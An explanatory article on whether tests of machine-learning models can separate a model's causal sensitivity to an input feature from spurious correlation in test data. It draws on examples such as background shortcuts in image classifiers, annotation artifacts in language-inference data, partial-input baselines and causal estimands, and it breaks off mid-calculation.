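# Whether Tests of Machine-Learning Models Can Tell Causal Sensitivity to an Input from Spurious Correlation

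## What is a model's causal sensitivity, and how does it differ from a correlation in the test data?

Causal sensitivity is how much a machine-learning model's output changes when one feature of its input changes and the rest stays the same. Suppose a model names the animal in a photograph, and someone replaces the grass under a cow with sand. If the answer switches from "cow" to "camel", the model is causally sensitive to the background. Researchers usually judge such models by counting correct answers on a fixed set of photographs, but a model can score well whether or not it is sensitive to the background.

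A model here is a function that takes an input (a photograph, a restaurant review) and returns an output (a category, a number of stars). Developers fit it to training data, a set of examples that pair each input with a label, the answer counted as correct. A feature is any property of the input that can vary between examples, such as the colour of the ground or the length of a review. After fitting the model, developers run it on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of test labels it matches. A benchmark is a test that many groups share so that they can compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into a learning problem, a dataset with a fixed split into training and test examples, a metric for scoring, and a public leaderboard. One of the paper's examples is MNIST, a set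 of small grey images of handwritten digits, on which current methods reach about 99.87%.

A benchmark score estimates how often a model will err on further examples from the same source as the test data, provided that the test examples are independent draws from that single source, there are enough of them, and none leaked into training. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that any further inference needs extra assumptions, which somebody has to state and defend. Such inferences include how the model would handle photographs from another country, or the same photograph with a different background.

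This gap is easy to overlook because developers tend to shuffle all their examples at random before splitting them into training and test sets. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that shuffling makes the test data more like the training data. For example, the original NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that both sets held a similar mix of writers. If nine cows in ten stand on grass in the whole collection, about nine in ten will also stand on grass in the test set after shuffling, and a model that has learned only to recognise grass will do well.

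### Four quantities

People who discuss whether a model "uses" some feature often slide between four different numbers:

1. The model's accuracy on the test set.
2. The association between the feature and the output, which is how differently the model answers, on average, on test examples that happen to have the feature and on those that happen to lack it.
3. The effect of the feature on the output, which is how the answers change when somebody sets the feature to a chosen value and leaves the rest alone. Setting a feature in this way is an intervention, and the usual notation is do(A = a). The mean change over a stated population of inputs is the average effect.
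4. The effect of the feature on the true label, which is how the correct answer itself would change if the feature changed in the world.

Anyone with the test set and the model's answers can compute the first two by counting. Measuring the third, causal sensitivity, requires an intervention or assumptions that stand in for one. The fourth is about cows and restaurants and does not depend on the model.

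How sensitive a model should be to a feature depends on whether the true label depends on that feature. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues) describes testers who change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and expect the predicted sentiment to stay the same, because the reviewer's real sentiment would. Where the true label does depend on a feature, zero sensitivity is a defect, as in a sentiment model whose output is unaffected by the word "not".

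Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, measured both the third and fourth quantities. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect of the meal (the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise) without changing the others. Five people then rated each of the resulting 15,089 texts from one to five stars. Two versions of a review that differ in one aspect form a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that should differ in only one feature. In the dataset's toy example, a review with a rude waiter gets four stars, and the same review with a friendly waiter gets five.

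Changing the food from bad to good raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars on average. It raised the predictions of BERT, a language model that Abraham and colleagues had fitted to the rating task, by 1.90. The same change in service raised the human ratings by 0.98 and the model's predictions by 1.42. Abraham and colleagues took the general agreement as a sign that the model had captured the real effects. That seems fair for food, but the model's response to service was about 45% larger than the human one, a difference that no accuracy score would have revealed.

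A feature can correlate with the correct label in a dataset even if changing the feature would not change the label, and it can also affect the label without correlating with it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows both cases in a miniature language where every sentence has a dish, a linking phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. Suppose that 90% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 90% of those about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts the label very well, but swapping it for "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment of any sentence. Now suppose instead that writers use "isn't" half the time, whether or not they liked the dish. "Delicious" then appears as often in complaints as in praise, so it has no correlation with the label, but replacing it with "disappointing" flips the label. A tester who screens features by their correlation with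 the label would flag "pizza" and clear "delicious".

### Cows, camels and a reversed ranking

In a standard example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can do well in training by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an ordinary cow on a beach. This thought experiment is based on a real observation in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which reported that image classifiers recognise cows on alpine pasture and often miss them on beaches. The problem persists, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses the same two animals and tries to fix it in training by separating each foreground from its background and recombining them at random.

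For example, a test set might contain 50 cows, 45 on grass and 5 on sand, and 50 camels, 45 on sand and 5 on grass. Model S responds only to the background, outputting "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. It correctly labels the 45 cows on grass and the 45 camels on sand, so its accuracy is 90%. Model O responds only to the animal. Because some animals are far away or half hidden, its accuracy is 85%, both on grass and on sand. S therefore ranks above O on a leaderboard.

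If the backgrounds are balanced, with 25 cows on grass, 25 on sand, and the same for the camels, S gets 25 cows and 25 camels right. Its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing. O stays at 85%, so the ranking of the two models reverses even though neither has changed.

S's accuracy equals the share of animals that stand on their usual background, so S scores higher than the other model only when that share is above 85%. In the first test, the share was 90%. S is the better choice for further photographs from that source, but its score is not evidence that it would be better on photographs from elsewhere.

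There is some reason to expect that many real rankings will not reverse. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that accuracies don't carry over from one dataset to another but rankings mostly do. Popular models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers also built a deliberately different dataset from noisy web data, trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, and got the same order again.

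That is good evidence about designs, but weaker evidence about a finished model that meets a changed test, because retraining gives every design a chance to learn whatever regularities the new data contain. A stable ranking can also mean that all the models rely on the background about equally. S and O swap ranks because they respond to different things.

### The opposite error

A tester might therefore tabulate each model's answers on the first test set by background. S outputs "cow" on all 50 grass images and on none of the sand images, an association of 100 points.

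Changing the background never changes O's answer. O outputs "cow" for 85% of cows and, by mistake, for 15% of camels. The grass images show 45 cows and 5 camels, so O outputs "cow" for an average of 38.25 + 0.75 = 39 of the 50 images, or 78%. The sand images show 5 cows and 45 camels, so the average is 4.25 + 6.75 = 11 of 50, or 22%. The tester sees this 56-point difference and wrongly concludes that O depends heavily on the background.

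The animal's species produces the entire 56-point difference, because it influences both the background in the photograph and O's answer. A variable that influences both the feature under study and the outcome is called a confounder, and it makes the two move together even when neither causes the other. The association disappears within each species. O outputs "cow" for 85% of cows and 15% of camels, whether the animal is on grass or sand. The idea behind statistical adjustment is to make the comparison within each group and then average over the groups. S would still show its full 100-point difference within each species.

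| | Model S | Model O (animal only) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original test | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy, balanced backgrounds | 50% | 85% |
| Association of grass with the answer "cow", original test | 100 points | 56 points |
| Effect on the answer of changing sand to grass | 100 points | 0 points |
| Effect on the true label of changing sand to grass | 0 points | 0 points |

The misleading association grows as O becomes more accurate. A version of O that identified every animal correctly would output "cow" on 90% of the grass images and 10% of the sand images, a gap of 80 points. So on an unbalanced test, the raw association does not show, even roughly, which model has the problem.

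*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this error in a working network. The network had to tell images of a single horizontal bar from images of a single vertical one. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Because the researchers controlled how the images were drawn, they could recolour any bar without changing its position or width. With enough training data, the network gave the same answer after the recolouring, so the effect of colour was zero. They then applied TCAV, a method that looks for a direction in the network's internal activity corresponding to a concept and checks how the output responds along it. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, which fell to zero when the researchers balanced the colours. They say the correlation between colour and label probably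 produced the high score. The images are very simple, which is why the true effect is known exactly.

Confounding also distorts comparisons between whole models. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that routes each user's query to one of several language models and sends the harder queries to the larger one. The logs may then show the larger model doing worse, because difficulty influenced both the choice of model and the result.

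A model's output can correlate strongly with one of its internal signals yet depend on it only weakly. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes small language models that researchers had trained to report their own internal signals, such as the activation of a neuron. On ordinary text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values, so the models would have passed a test that used only such text. When the researchers intervened on the signals, the correlation was low, especially for signals in late layers at early positions in the text. The models had probably learned to infer the values from the text without using the signals.

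### A model can run twice, a patient cannot

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions, developed around subjects much harder to study than a classifier. A doctor who gives a patient one drug never observes what the other drug would have done. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) compares causal inference to filling in a table in which every row has one known outcome and one missing outcome. Giving the second drug later does not supply the missing outcome because, as *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016) notes, the patient is by then no longer in exactly the same state.

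A model with fixed parameters has no such history. A tester can run it on a photograph, edit the photograph, reset the model and run it again, and so observe both outcomes for the same case. If the output is partly random, the tester can repeat each run and take the average. This makes interventions on inputs an attractive form of evaluation, but they measure only the third of the four quantities. To learn how the true label responds, somebody still has to judge the edited input, as the raters of the restaurant reviews did.

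A tester must also decide what to edit. Goyal and colleagues state that their definition assumes a tester can change one concept and leave all the others as they were. To find out whether a classifier for doctors depends on sex, they say, one would ideally replace each man in an image with a woman in the same clothes and position, which they call a difficult task. Changing only the background is no simpler, because moving a cow from pasture to beach may also alter the light on its flank, the shadow beneath it and how much of its legs the grass hides.

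The same thing happens in text, where the changed words can be counted. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) shifts the gender encoded in a language model's internal representation of a text, then turns the result back into words. In one set of results, "him" and "mr" became more likely, as hoped, but so did "adventure", "watch" and "serve". Elsewhere in the results, "grace" and "happy" became more likely. The procedure also sometimes paraphrased the text. Whether "adventure" is part of the feature being tested or a separate change that accompanied it depends on what the tester means by gender, which can't be settled by running the model more times.

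### Spurious for what purpose?

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the correct label that holds in the data at hand but that developers do not want the model to rely on. The standard example is the link between the background and the label in the cow test. The definition has to refer to what developers want.

Statisticians define spurious correlation more narrowly, as a correlation that comes from chance or a third variable rather than from one thing causing the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the range of the tide, which correlates with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon drives both. The correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but someone could still use the brightness of the night to predict the tides reasonably well.

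Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlation and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The most common objection to a correlation, in 126 papers, was that it fails to generalise to new data. Another 104 objected that the feature is irrelevant to the task, 80 that relying on it does harm, and 53 that a human would not use it (a paper could count more than once). One of these objections can apply to a correlation when another does not. Bell and Wang describe a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to use a metal token, which technicians place on the patient in a slightly different spot at each hospital. The token is irrelevant to the lungs, and no physician would diagnose from it, but it may continue to predict how common the disease is within the same hospitals.

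Veitch and colleagues, who approach the question mathematically, similarly conclude that the analyst must judge, given the application, whether a model may use a film's genre to predict the sentiment of a review. Eisenstein goes further and argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain.

Once a tester has decided what counts as changing the background and which photographs to average over, Model S's sensitivity to the background is 100 points, whoever uses the model. That sensitivity may suit a picture editor who wants a quick way to sort pastoral scenes from desert ones. Someone who needs to find stray camels on farmland cannot use S, because it labels every one of them a cow.

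## How can a model score well without using the input a test is meant to check?

A model can score well without using the intended input if an easier cue also predicts the label and the test set comes from the same collection as the training set. Researchers call a rule that relies on such a cue a shortcut. Splitting the collection at random gives both sets nearly the same correlation between cue and label. If the word "not" points to the right answer in 90% of a collection of two-way questions, it will do so in 900 of 1,000 test questions, give or take ten or so. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors, and following the cue removes most of them, so the model learns the cue and scores about 90% on the test.

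The score a shortcut can reach depends on how strongly it correlates with the label. Every photograph has a background, so Model S's accuracy was the share of animals on their usual ground. Most cues, however, appear in only some examples. If a cue is present in a share c of examples and agrees with the label in a share p of those, and the model gets a share g of the others right by other means, its accuracy is cp + (1 − c)g. With c = 0.3, p = 0.9 and g = 0.5, accuracy is 62%. Relying on a rare cue adds little to the score but also causes few errors, because they occur only in the share c(1 − p) of examples where the cue is present and wrong, which is 3% here.

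### Sentence pairs that gave away their labels

The classic case is natural language inference, in which a model labels a pair of sentences. The correct label is entailment if the first sentence (the premise) makes the second (the hypothesis) true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it leaves it open. For a dataset called SNLI, crowd workers read a premise, such as the caption of a photograph, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Crowd workers did the same for a later dataset, MultiNLI, with premises from a wider range of genres.

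Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises, which should be needed to judge whether the hypotheses follow. The classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

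These clues came from the crowd workers' writing habits. They often contradicted a caption by negating it or writing that somebody was sleeping. They wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a cause, and entailed ones by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have taught them some of this. The worked example used a caption about two dogs running through a field, and its hypotheses mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". Patterns that come from how people wrote or labelled the data are called annotation artifacts.

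Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into the examples their classifier had got right ("easy") and the ones it had got wrong ("hard"). Three of the best models of the time scored 92–93% on the easy SNLI examples and 69–73% on the hard ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The evidence is indirect, because examples without a telltale word may also be harder for other reasons, and 70% is still far above guessing. The three models also ranked in the same order on the hard examples as on the full test, for SNLI and both MultiNLI sets.

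Deleting the easy examples doesn't necessarily repair such a dataset. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the remaining uses are in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so the word becomes a cue against contradiction. Using language models to write the hypotheses hasn't helped much either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also label these hypotheses without the premises. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those from other language models than on SNLI, so the models may produce similar artifacts.

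### Making a shortcut fail

A shortcut can also involve both sentences. In MultiNLI's training data, if every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 examples that fit this rule and 261 that break it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time when it applies. The exceptions are less than 0.1% of the 392,702 training examples, so always following the rule would cause a model to get only about seven answers wrong in a random test set of 10,000.

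McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. On this test, this rule and two narrower versions of it give the wrong answer half the time. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge", although the words are the same. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, the language model that rated restaurant reviews in *CEBaB*. They then retrained the models with 30,000 new HANS-style examples added to the training data.

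| BERT's accuracy | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on MultiNLI plus HANS-style examples |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI test | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| HANS pairs where the shortcut is right | 95–99% | 100% |
| HANS pairs where the shortcut is wrong | 4–16% | 100% |

The two versions of BERT differ by 0.3 points on the ordinary test and by at least 84 points where the shortcut fails. The difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain the first version's failure, because online workers were about equally accurate on pairs where the first sentence entailed the second (75%) and pairs where it did not (77%), and three linguists averaged 97%.

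The perfect scores after retraining overstate what BERT had learned, because the new examples used the same templates as the test. When McCoy and colleagues withheld some sentence types from the retraining, BERT handled several of them well but scored 0% on others. They also tested BERT on another group's sentences, which involve comparisons and use a different vocabulary. Where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, retraining raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on the short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones.

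Among the older models, ESIM, which reads a sentence word by word, scored 77% on MultiNLI, and SPINN, which receives a diagram of the sentence's grammar, scored 67%. SPINN did better on the HANS pairs that break the three rules, scoring 2%, 6% and 11% against ESIM's 1%, 2% and 1%. Random answers would score 50%, so this reversal is better evidence of how strictly each model followed the shortcuts than of which was better at inference.

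### Questions about images, without the images

Some tests of vision-language models, which take an image and a question together, also let models score well without using the image. Testers check for this by withholding the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports that text-only models correctly answered 66.7% of AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% of MMMU, a set of questions requiring expert knowledge.

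Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways a model can do this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. The first is to use general knowledge. A model can estimate the height of a refrigerator without using the video it appears in, because most refrigerators are about the same height. The second is to use a regularity in the particular test. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them, and bookcases are the closer object in none of the 42 that involve them.

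To tell the routes apart, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every question. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, but did not raise it on MMMU. Yet GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image. Success on MMMU without images therefore seems to come mostly from knowledge that models already have, some of which may come from prior exposure to the test items.

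A question generator can preserve correlations just as a random split does. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. Much of the gain may therefore not reflect better spatial understanding.

On the full VSI-Bench, the trained model scored 12.4 points higher with video than without it. Removing the 54% of questions most predictable from answer statistics widened that gap to 16.7 points, while removing the same number at random left it at 12.4. Benchmark designers can also avoid the problem from the start, at least for some kinds of question. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a benchmark on which six open models score about 1–9% without the image.

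Reading a model's explanation is a poor substitute for these checks. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that models given no image often described one anyway, and the descriptions looked no different from those they wrote when given an image.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model that received only the question scored 55.3%, ahead of two systems that also received the X-ray (47.9% and 46.6%). On the 452 questions about a finding that was always present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate of the systems that take both image and question, by 4.5 points. Answering yes every time would have scored 100% on those questions, and the language model had a strong tendency to answer yes.

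On the questions whose answers depend on the X-ray, Gemma led by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on yes cases and the accuracy on no cases, so a constant answer scores 50%. But on the always-present questions alone, a model with no access to the X-ray would have ranked above the best model with access to it.

### What a partial-input baseline proves

A classifier trained only on hypotheses is an example of a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of each input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The tester picks one part of the input, removes everything else from the training and test examples, trains a model from scratch and tests it. A high score shows that this part predicts the label in the dataset, so a model could use it as a shortcut.

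The success of a model trained on partial inputs does not prove that a model trained on whole inputs takes the same shortcut, because they are different models. Deleting the premise or image from a trained model's input does not settle the matter either, since the model may respond oddly to an input unlike anything in its training. For example, when Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with the same image of random noise, three systems that normally used the X-ray answered no to every question about a finding, apart from those they left unanswered.

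A low score on partial input doesn't prove that the data is clean either. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each premise (A, C or E) and each hypothesis (B, D or F) in SNLI. A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction, A with D neutral, and so on, so each code word alone was compatible with all three labels. A model given only one sentence of the pair can't use the code, but a model given both can score 100% without understanding either.

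Real data contain milder versions of this. On the ordinary SNLI, a BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the classifier now solved 15% of the examples it had previously failed. One of these paired the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the single word "camera". The label is contradiction, presumably because people who face a camera in photo captions tend to be smiling, a pattern that no check on the hypothesis alone would have found.

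Partial-input checks still find shortcuts in new kinds of test. In some recent benchmarks, a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed task and picks out the step where the agent went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replaying the task could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures in one benchmark, τ-bench. Where few failures have such a step, the labelled step is almost always where the agent gave up, so a rule that picks the last step is almost always right. When only the confirmed cases were scored, the best score achievable from a step's position alone fell to nearly random.

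*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether a model uses a cue like this by editing the log so that the cue moves but the error stays in place. If the model's answer moves with the cue, the model was using it.

### Swapping in part of another example

Writing edits by hand is slow. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automate a cruder version, which they call the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test:

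1. Run the model on ordinary pairs, and keep those for which it reports some relation between the two parts, such as entailment or contradiction.
2. Replace one part, such as the premise, with the same part of another example chosen at random. The two parts should now be unrelated, so the correct answer should become "neutral" or its equivalent.
3. Run the model again, and compute the share of its answers that change. Repeat with five random replacements for each pair and average.

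A model that ignores the premise gives the same answer every time and scores 0%. The method assumes that random pairs are unrelated, so Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped examples per dataset by hand. The assumption held for 92–100% of the examples in the ten datasets they used. They dropped SNLI, where it held for only 70%, because so many of its captions are about a man, a woman or a boy that two random captions can easily seem to describe the same person.

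The results depended more on the dataset than on the model. On RTE, an older inference dataset, models changed 97–100% of their answers when the premise was unrelated to the hypothesis. On MultiNLI the range was 47–82%, so even the best model kept about a fifth of its answers. In a test with photographs, the model BLIP changed 90% of its answers when given a random question and 65% when given a random image.

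Elazar and colleagues also compared these figures with partial-input baselines. Where a baseline beat always choosing the most common label by less than 10 points, nearly all the full models responded strongly to the swap. High baselines were poor predictors of the response. On MultiNLI, the baselines were 20–30 points above that level, and full models often ignored the premise. On reading-comprehension datasets, the baselines were 32–71 points above it, yet full models changed more than 95% of their answers. This is the best evidence here that a model doesn't necessarily use a shortcut that is available to it.

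Test accuracy can also rise while a model becomes less sensitive to changes in its input. When Elazar and colleagues put worked examples from MultiNLI into the prompt of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, its accuracy improved, but the share of answers that changed after a swap fell from 93% with no examples to 62% with three sets of them. They also added swapped pairs to the training data of another model, T5-large. The share of its answers that changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 89.3%, much as BERT's had barely moved after the HANS retraining.

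A high score on this test is weaker evidence than a low one. The swap changes everything about the premise, so it cannot show which feature the model responded to. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that only counts shared words would do very well, because random pairs share few words, but would then fail HANS. A model whose answers change after any edit would also appear to use the premise.

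Lotfinia and colleagues account for erratic answers by swapping each X-ray with one from a patient for whom the correct answer is the opposite and, separately, with one from a patient for whom it is the same. Four systems changed 48–60% of their correct answers after the opposite-answer swap and 18–26% after the same-answer swap, so they responded to the medical content, but they kept about half of their answers when they should have changed them. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% after the opposite-answer swap and 13.6% after the same-answer swap. Because these rates are so close, the model probably wasn't following the finding at all, though the 15.0% alone would suggest weak use of the X-ray.

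### An audit that left the rankings much as they were

A model can sometimes pick out the true answer from its wording alone, without seeing the question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. The current version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. They gave a simple classifier six facts about the wording of each answer, including its length, its number of negations and how much it hedged. Without the question, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the count of negations was also removed, its accuracy fell to 62.5%.

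Negation is only partly a spurious cue here, because the questions are about popular misconceptions and the truth is often that something does not happen. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, negation should not reveal so much about which answers are true.

One remedy is to remove the pair of answers that most reinforces the overall pattern, refit the classifier, and repeat until it can barely separate true answers from false ones. The last step is to put back any removed pairs that don't make the answers easier to separate. This left 476 pairs, on which the classifier was 52.2% accurate.

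The rankings of 14 open models on the full set and on the pruned set had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Any smaller test will change a ranking slightly, so 50 random subsets of 476 pairs were also compared with the full set. Their average correlation was 0.961, with a standard deviation of 0.034. About 8% of the random subsets disagreed with the full ranking more than the pruned set did. Pruning may have had a small effect on the order, but these data can't distinguish it from the effect of having fewer questions.

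A ranking can stay stable because all the models rely on the cue about equally, and that may have happened here. The 14 models were also small, with at most about 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

The cues had a clearer effect on classifiers trained on TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues built nine from existing language models and tested them on new questions whose false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length. Five did significantly better after training on the pruned set than on the full one. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% with the full set and 45.0% with the pruned set, which is still below chance. On questions with naturally worded answers, none of the nine changed significantly.

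### How common are such faults?

Nobody has counted the benchmarks that contain a usable shortcut, but in *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often designers take steps that would help catch one. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from major conferences between 2018 and 2024. They looked for evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score indicates the ability the test is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Of the articles that defined the ability, 47.8% used a definition that is open to dispute.

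These counts cover reporting practices, so a benchmark can do badly on them and still be sound. They also involve a good deal of judgement. Most articles had one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on 46 that the team reviewed twice (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out tests that companies release without going through a conference.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately for skills that a benchmark requires but is not meant to measure, and checking whether a model's errors follow some confounder instead of the intended ability. They also warn against building a test from whatever examples are easy to get, as 27.0% of the benchmarks were. For instance, the AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict its score on similar problems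 with larger numbers.

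## What does causal inference say an evaluation should measure?

In causal inference, researchers first define the exact quantity they want to know, called the estimand, and then ask whether they can determine it from their data. A model's sensitivity to a feature has several possible estimands, and their values can be very different for the same model.

Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x, and let x(a) be the same input after someone sets feature A to a. In the cow test, A is the background, and f is 1 if the model answers "cow" and 0 if it answers "camel". The effect on one photograph is f(x(grass)) − f(x(sand)), which can be 1, 0 or −1. The average effect is E[f(x(grass)) − f(x(sand))], where E is the average over a stated population of photographs. The effect within a subgroup is the same average over only some of those photographs, such as the ones of camels.

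An average effect can be zero even if every answer changes. Suppose that replacing sand with grass changes a model's answer from "camel" to "cow" for half the photographs and from "cow" to "camel" for the other half. If the first change counts as +1 and the second as −1, the average is zero. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature's causal relevance as the largest difference in the distribution of outcomes between any two settings of the feature. This measure would also be zero here, because the model answers "cow" for half the photographs on either background. To detect the effect, a tester has to compare the two answers for each photograph and count how many differ.

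The choice of population matters just as much. A third hypothetical model, T, recognises every cow on any background and every camel on sand, but answers "cow" for 40% of camels on grass. The background has no effect on its answers for cows and a 40-point effect for camels, so the average effect depends on the share of camels in the population.

| Population of photographs | Share of camels | Average effect of grass, compared with sand |
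|---|---|---|
| Camels only | 100% | 40 points |
| Sand photographs in the original test | 90% | 36 points |
| The whole original test | 50% | 20 points |
| Grass photographs in the original test | 10% | 4 points |
| A farm with one stray camel per 100 animals | 1% | 0.4 points |

All five numbers are correct, but a farmer who saw only the last might buy T to find stray camels, and T would miss 40% of the camels on grass.

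The choice of feature can also change which model looks most sensitive. In *Causally Estimating the Sensitivity of Neural NLP Models to Spurious Features*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) gave film reviews random labels, then altered some of the reviews with one label, for example by shuffling their words. The alteration was then the only clue to the label, and they measured how much it raised a trained model's accuracy. Averaged over eight kinds of alteration, the most sensitive of four models was TextRNN, the only one without prior training on a large body of text. It scored 1.74 on their combined scale, against 1.63–1.67 for the others. But for shuffled words it was by far the least sensitive, at 0.59 against 1.60–1.77. The results also depended on how many training reviews were altered. When all the reviews with one label were, every model learned to rely fully on the alteration. These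 scores therefore measure how readily a model picks up a cue in training, which is a different estimand from the sensitivity of a finished model.

### Direct and total effects

A feature can affect a model's output by more than one route, and a tester may want to measure only some of them. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with simple word problems. In one, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, and the model must work out how many he has now.

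If the numbers become 12 and 20, the correct answer rises from 25 to 32, and the model's answer should change. If they become 5 and 20, the correct answer is still 25, and the model's answer should stay the same. The total effect of the numbers includes every route from them to the model's answer. The direct effect leaves out the route through the correct answer, but would include, for instance, a tendency to answer 200 whenever the number 100 appears.

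Stolfo and colleagues define both effects as averages of a distance δ(P, P′) between the model's predictions before and after the change. For the total effect, they draw the new numbers from P(N), the distribution over all allowed numbers. For the direct effect, they draw them from P(N | G), the distribution over numbers that give the same correct result G. The simplest δ is 1 if the model's top answer changes and 0 otherwise.

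A tester needs to measure both effects, because either one alone can make a bad model look good. A model that answers 25 to everything has a direct effect of zero, which is ideal, but its total effect is also zero. If a model gives a new answer after any change, its total effect is high, but its direct effect is just as high.

Stolfo and colleagues tested thirteen GPT models on 437 templates for two-number problems, using whole numbers up to 300. Most of the models changed their answers almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. The best, OpenAI's Davinci-003, changed its answer after only 17% of the edits that preserved the result (the direct effect), and its total effect was 84 points higher. On three-number problems, its direct effect rose to 87%. A report that Davinci-003 was robust to changes in the numbers would have been fair for the two-number problems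 but badly wrong for the three-number ones. Newer models are much better at mathematics, but testers can measure them the same way.

### Adjusting for a confounder

Sometimes a tester cannot edit the inputs and has only the original examples and the model's answers. If the confounder Z is known, the back-door adjustment formula may still give the average effect:

E[f | do(a)] = sum over z of E[f | a, z] P(z)

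The left side is what the average output would be if somebody set the feature to a in every input. To calculate the right side, the tester takes the examples that already have the value a, finds the average output at each value z of the confounder, and averages these results, weighting each by how common z is in the whole population.

In the original cow test, the confounder is the species, and half the animals are cows. On grass, T answers "cow" for all the cows and 40% of the camels. On sand, it does so for all the cows and none of the camels. The formula gives:

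- E[f | do(grass)] = 1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7
- E[f | do(sand)] = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

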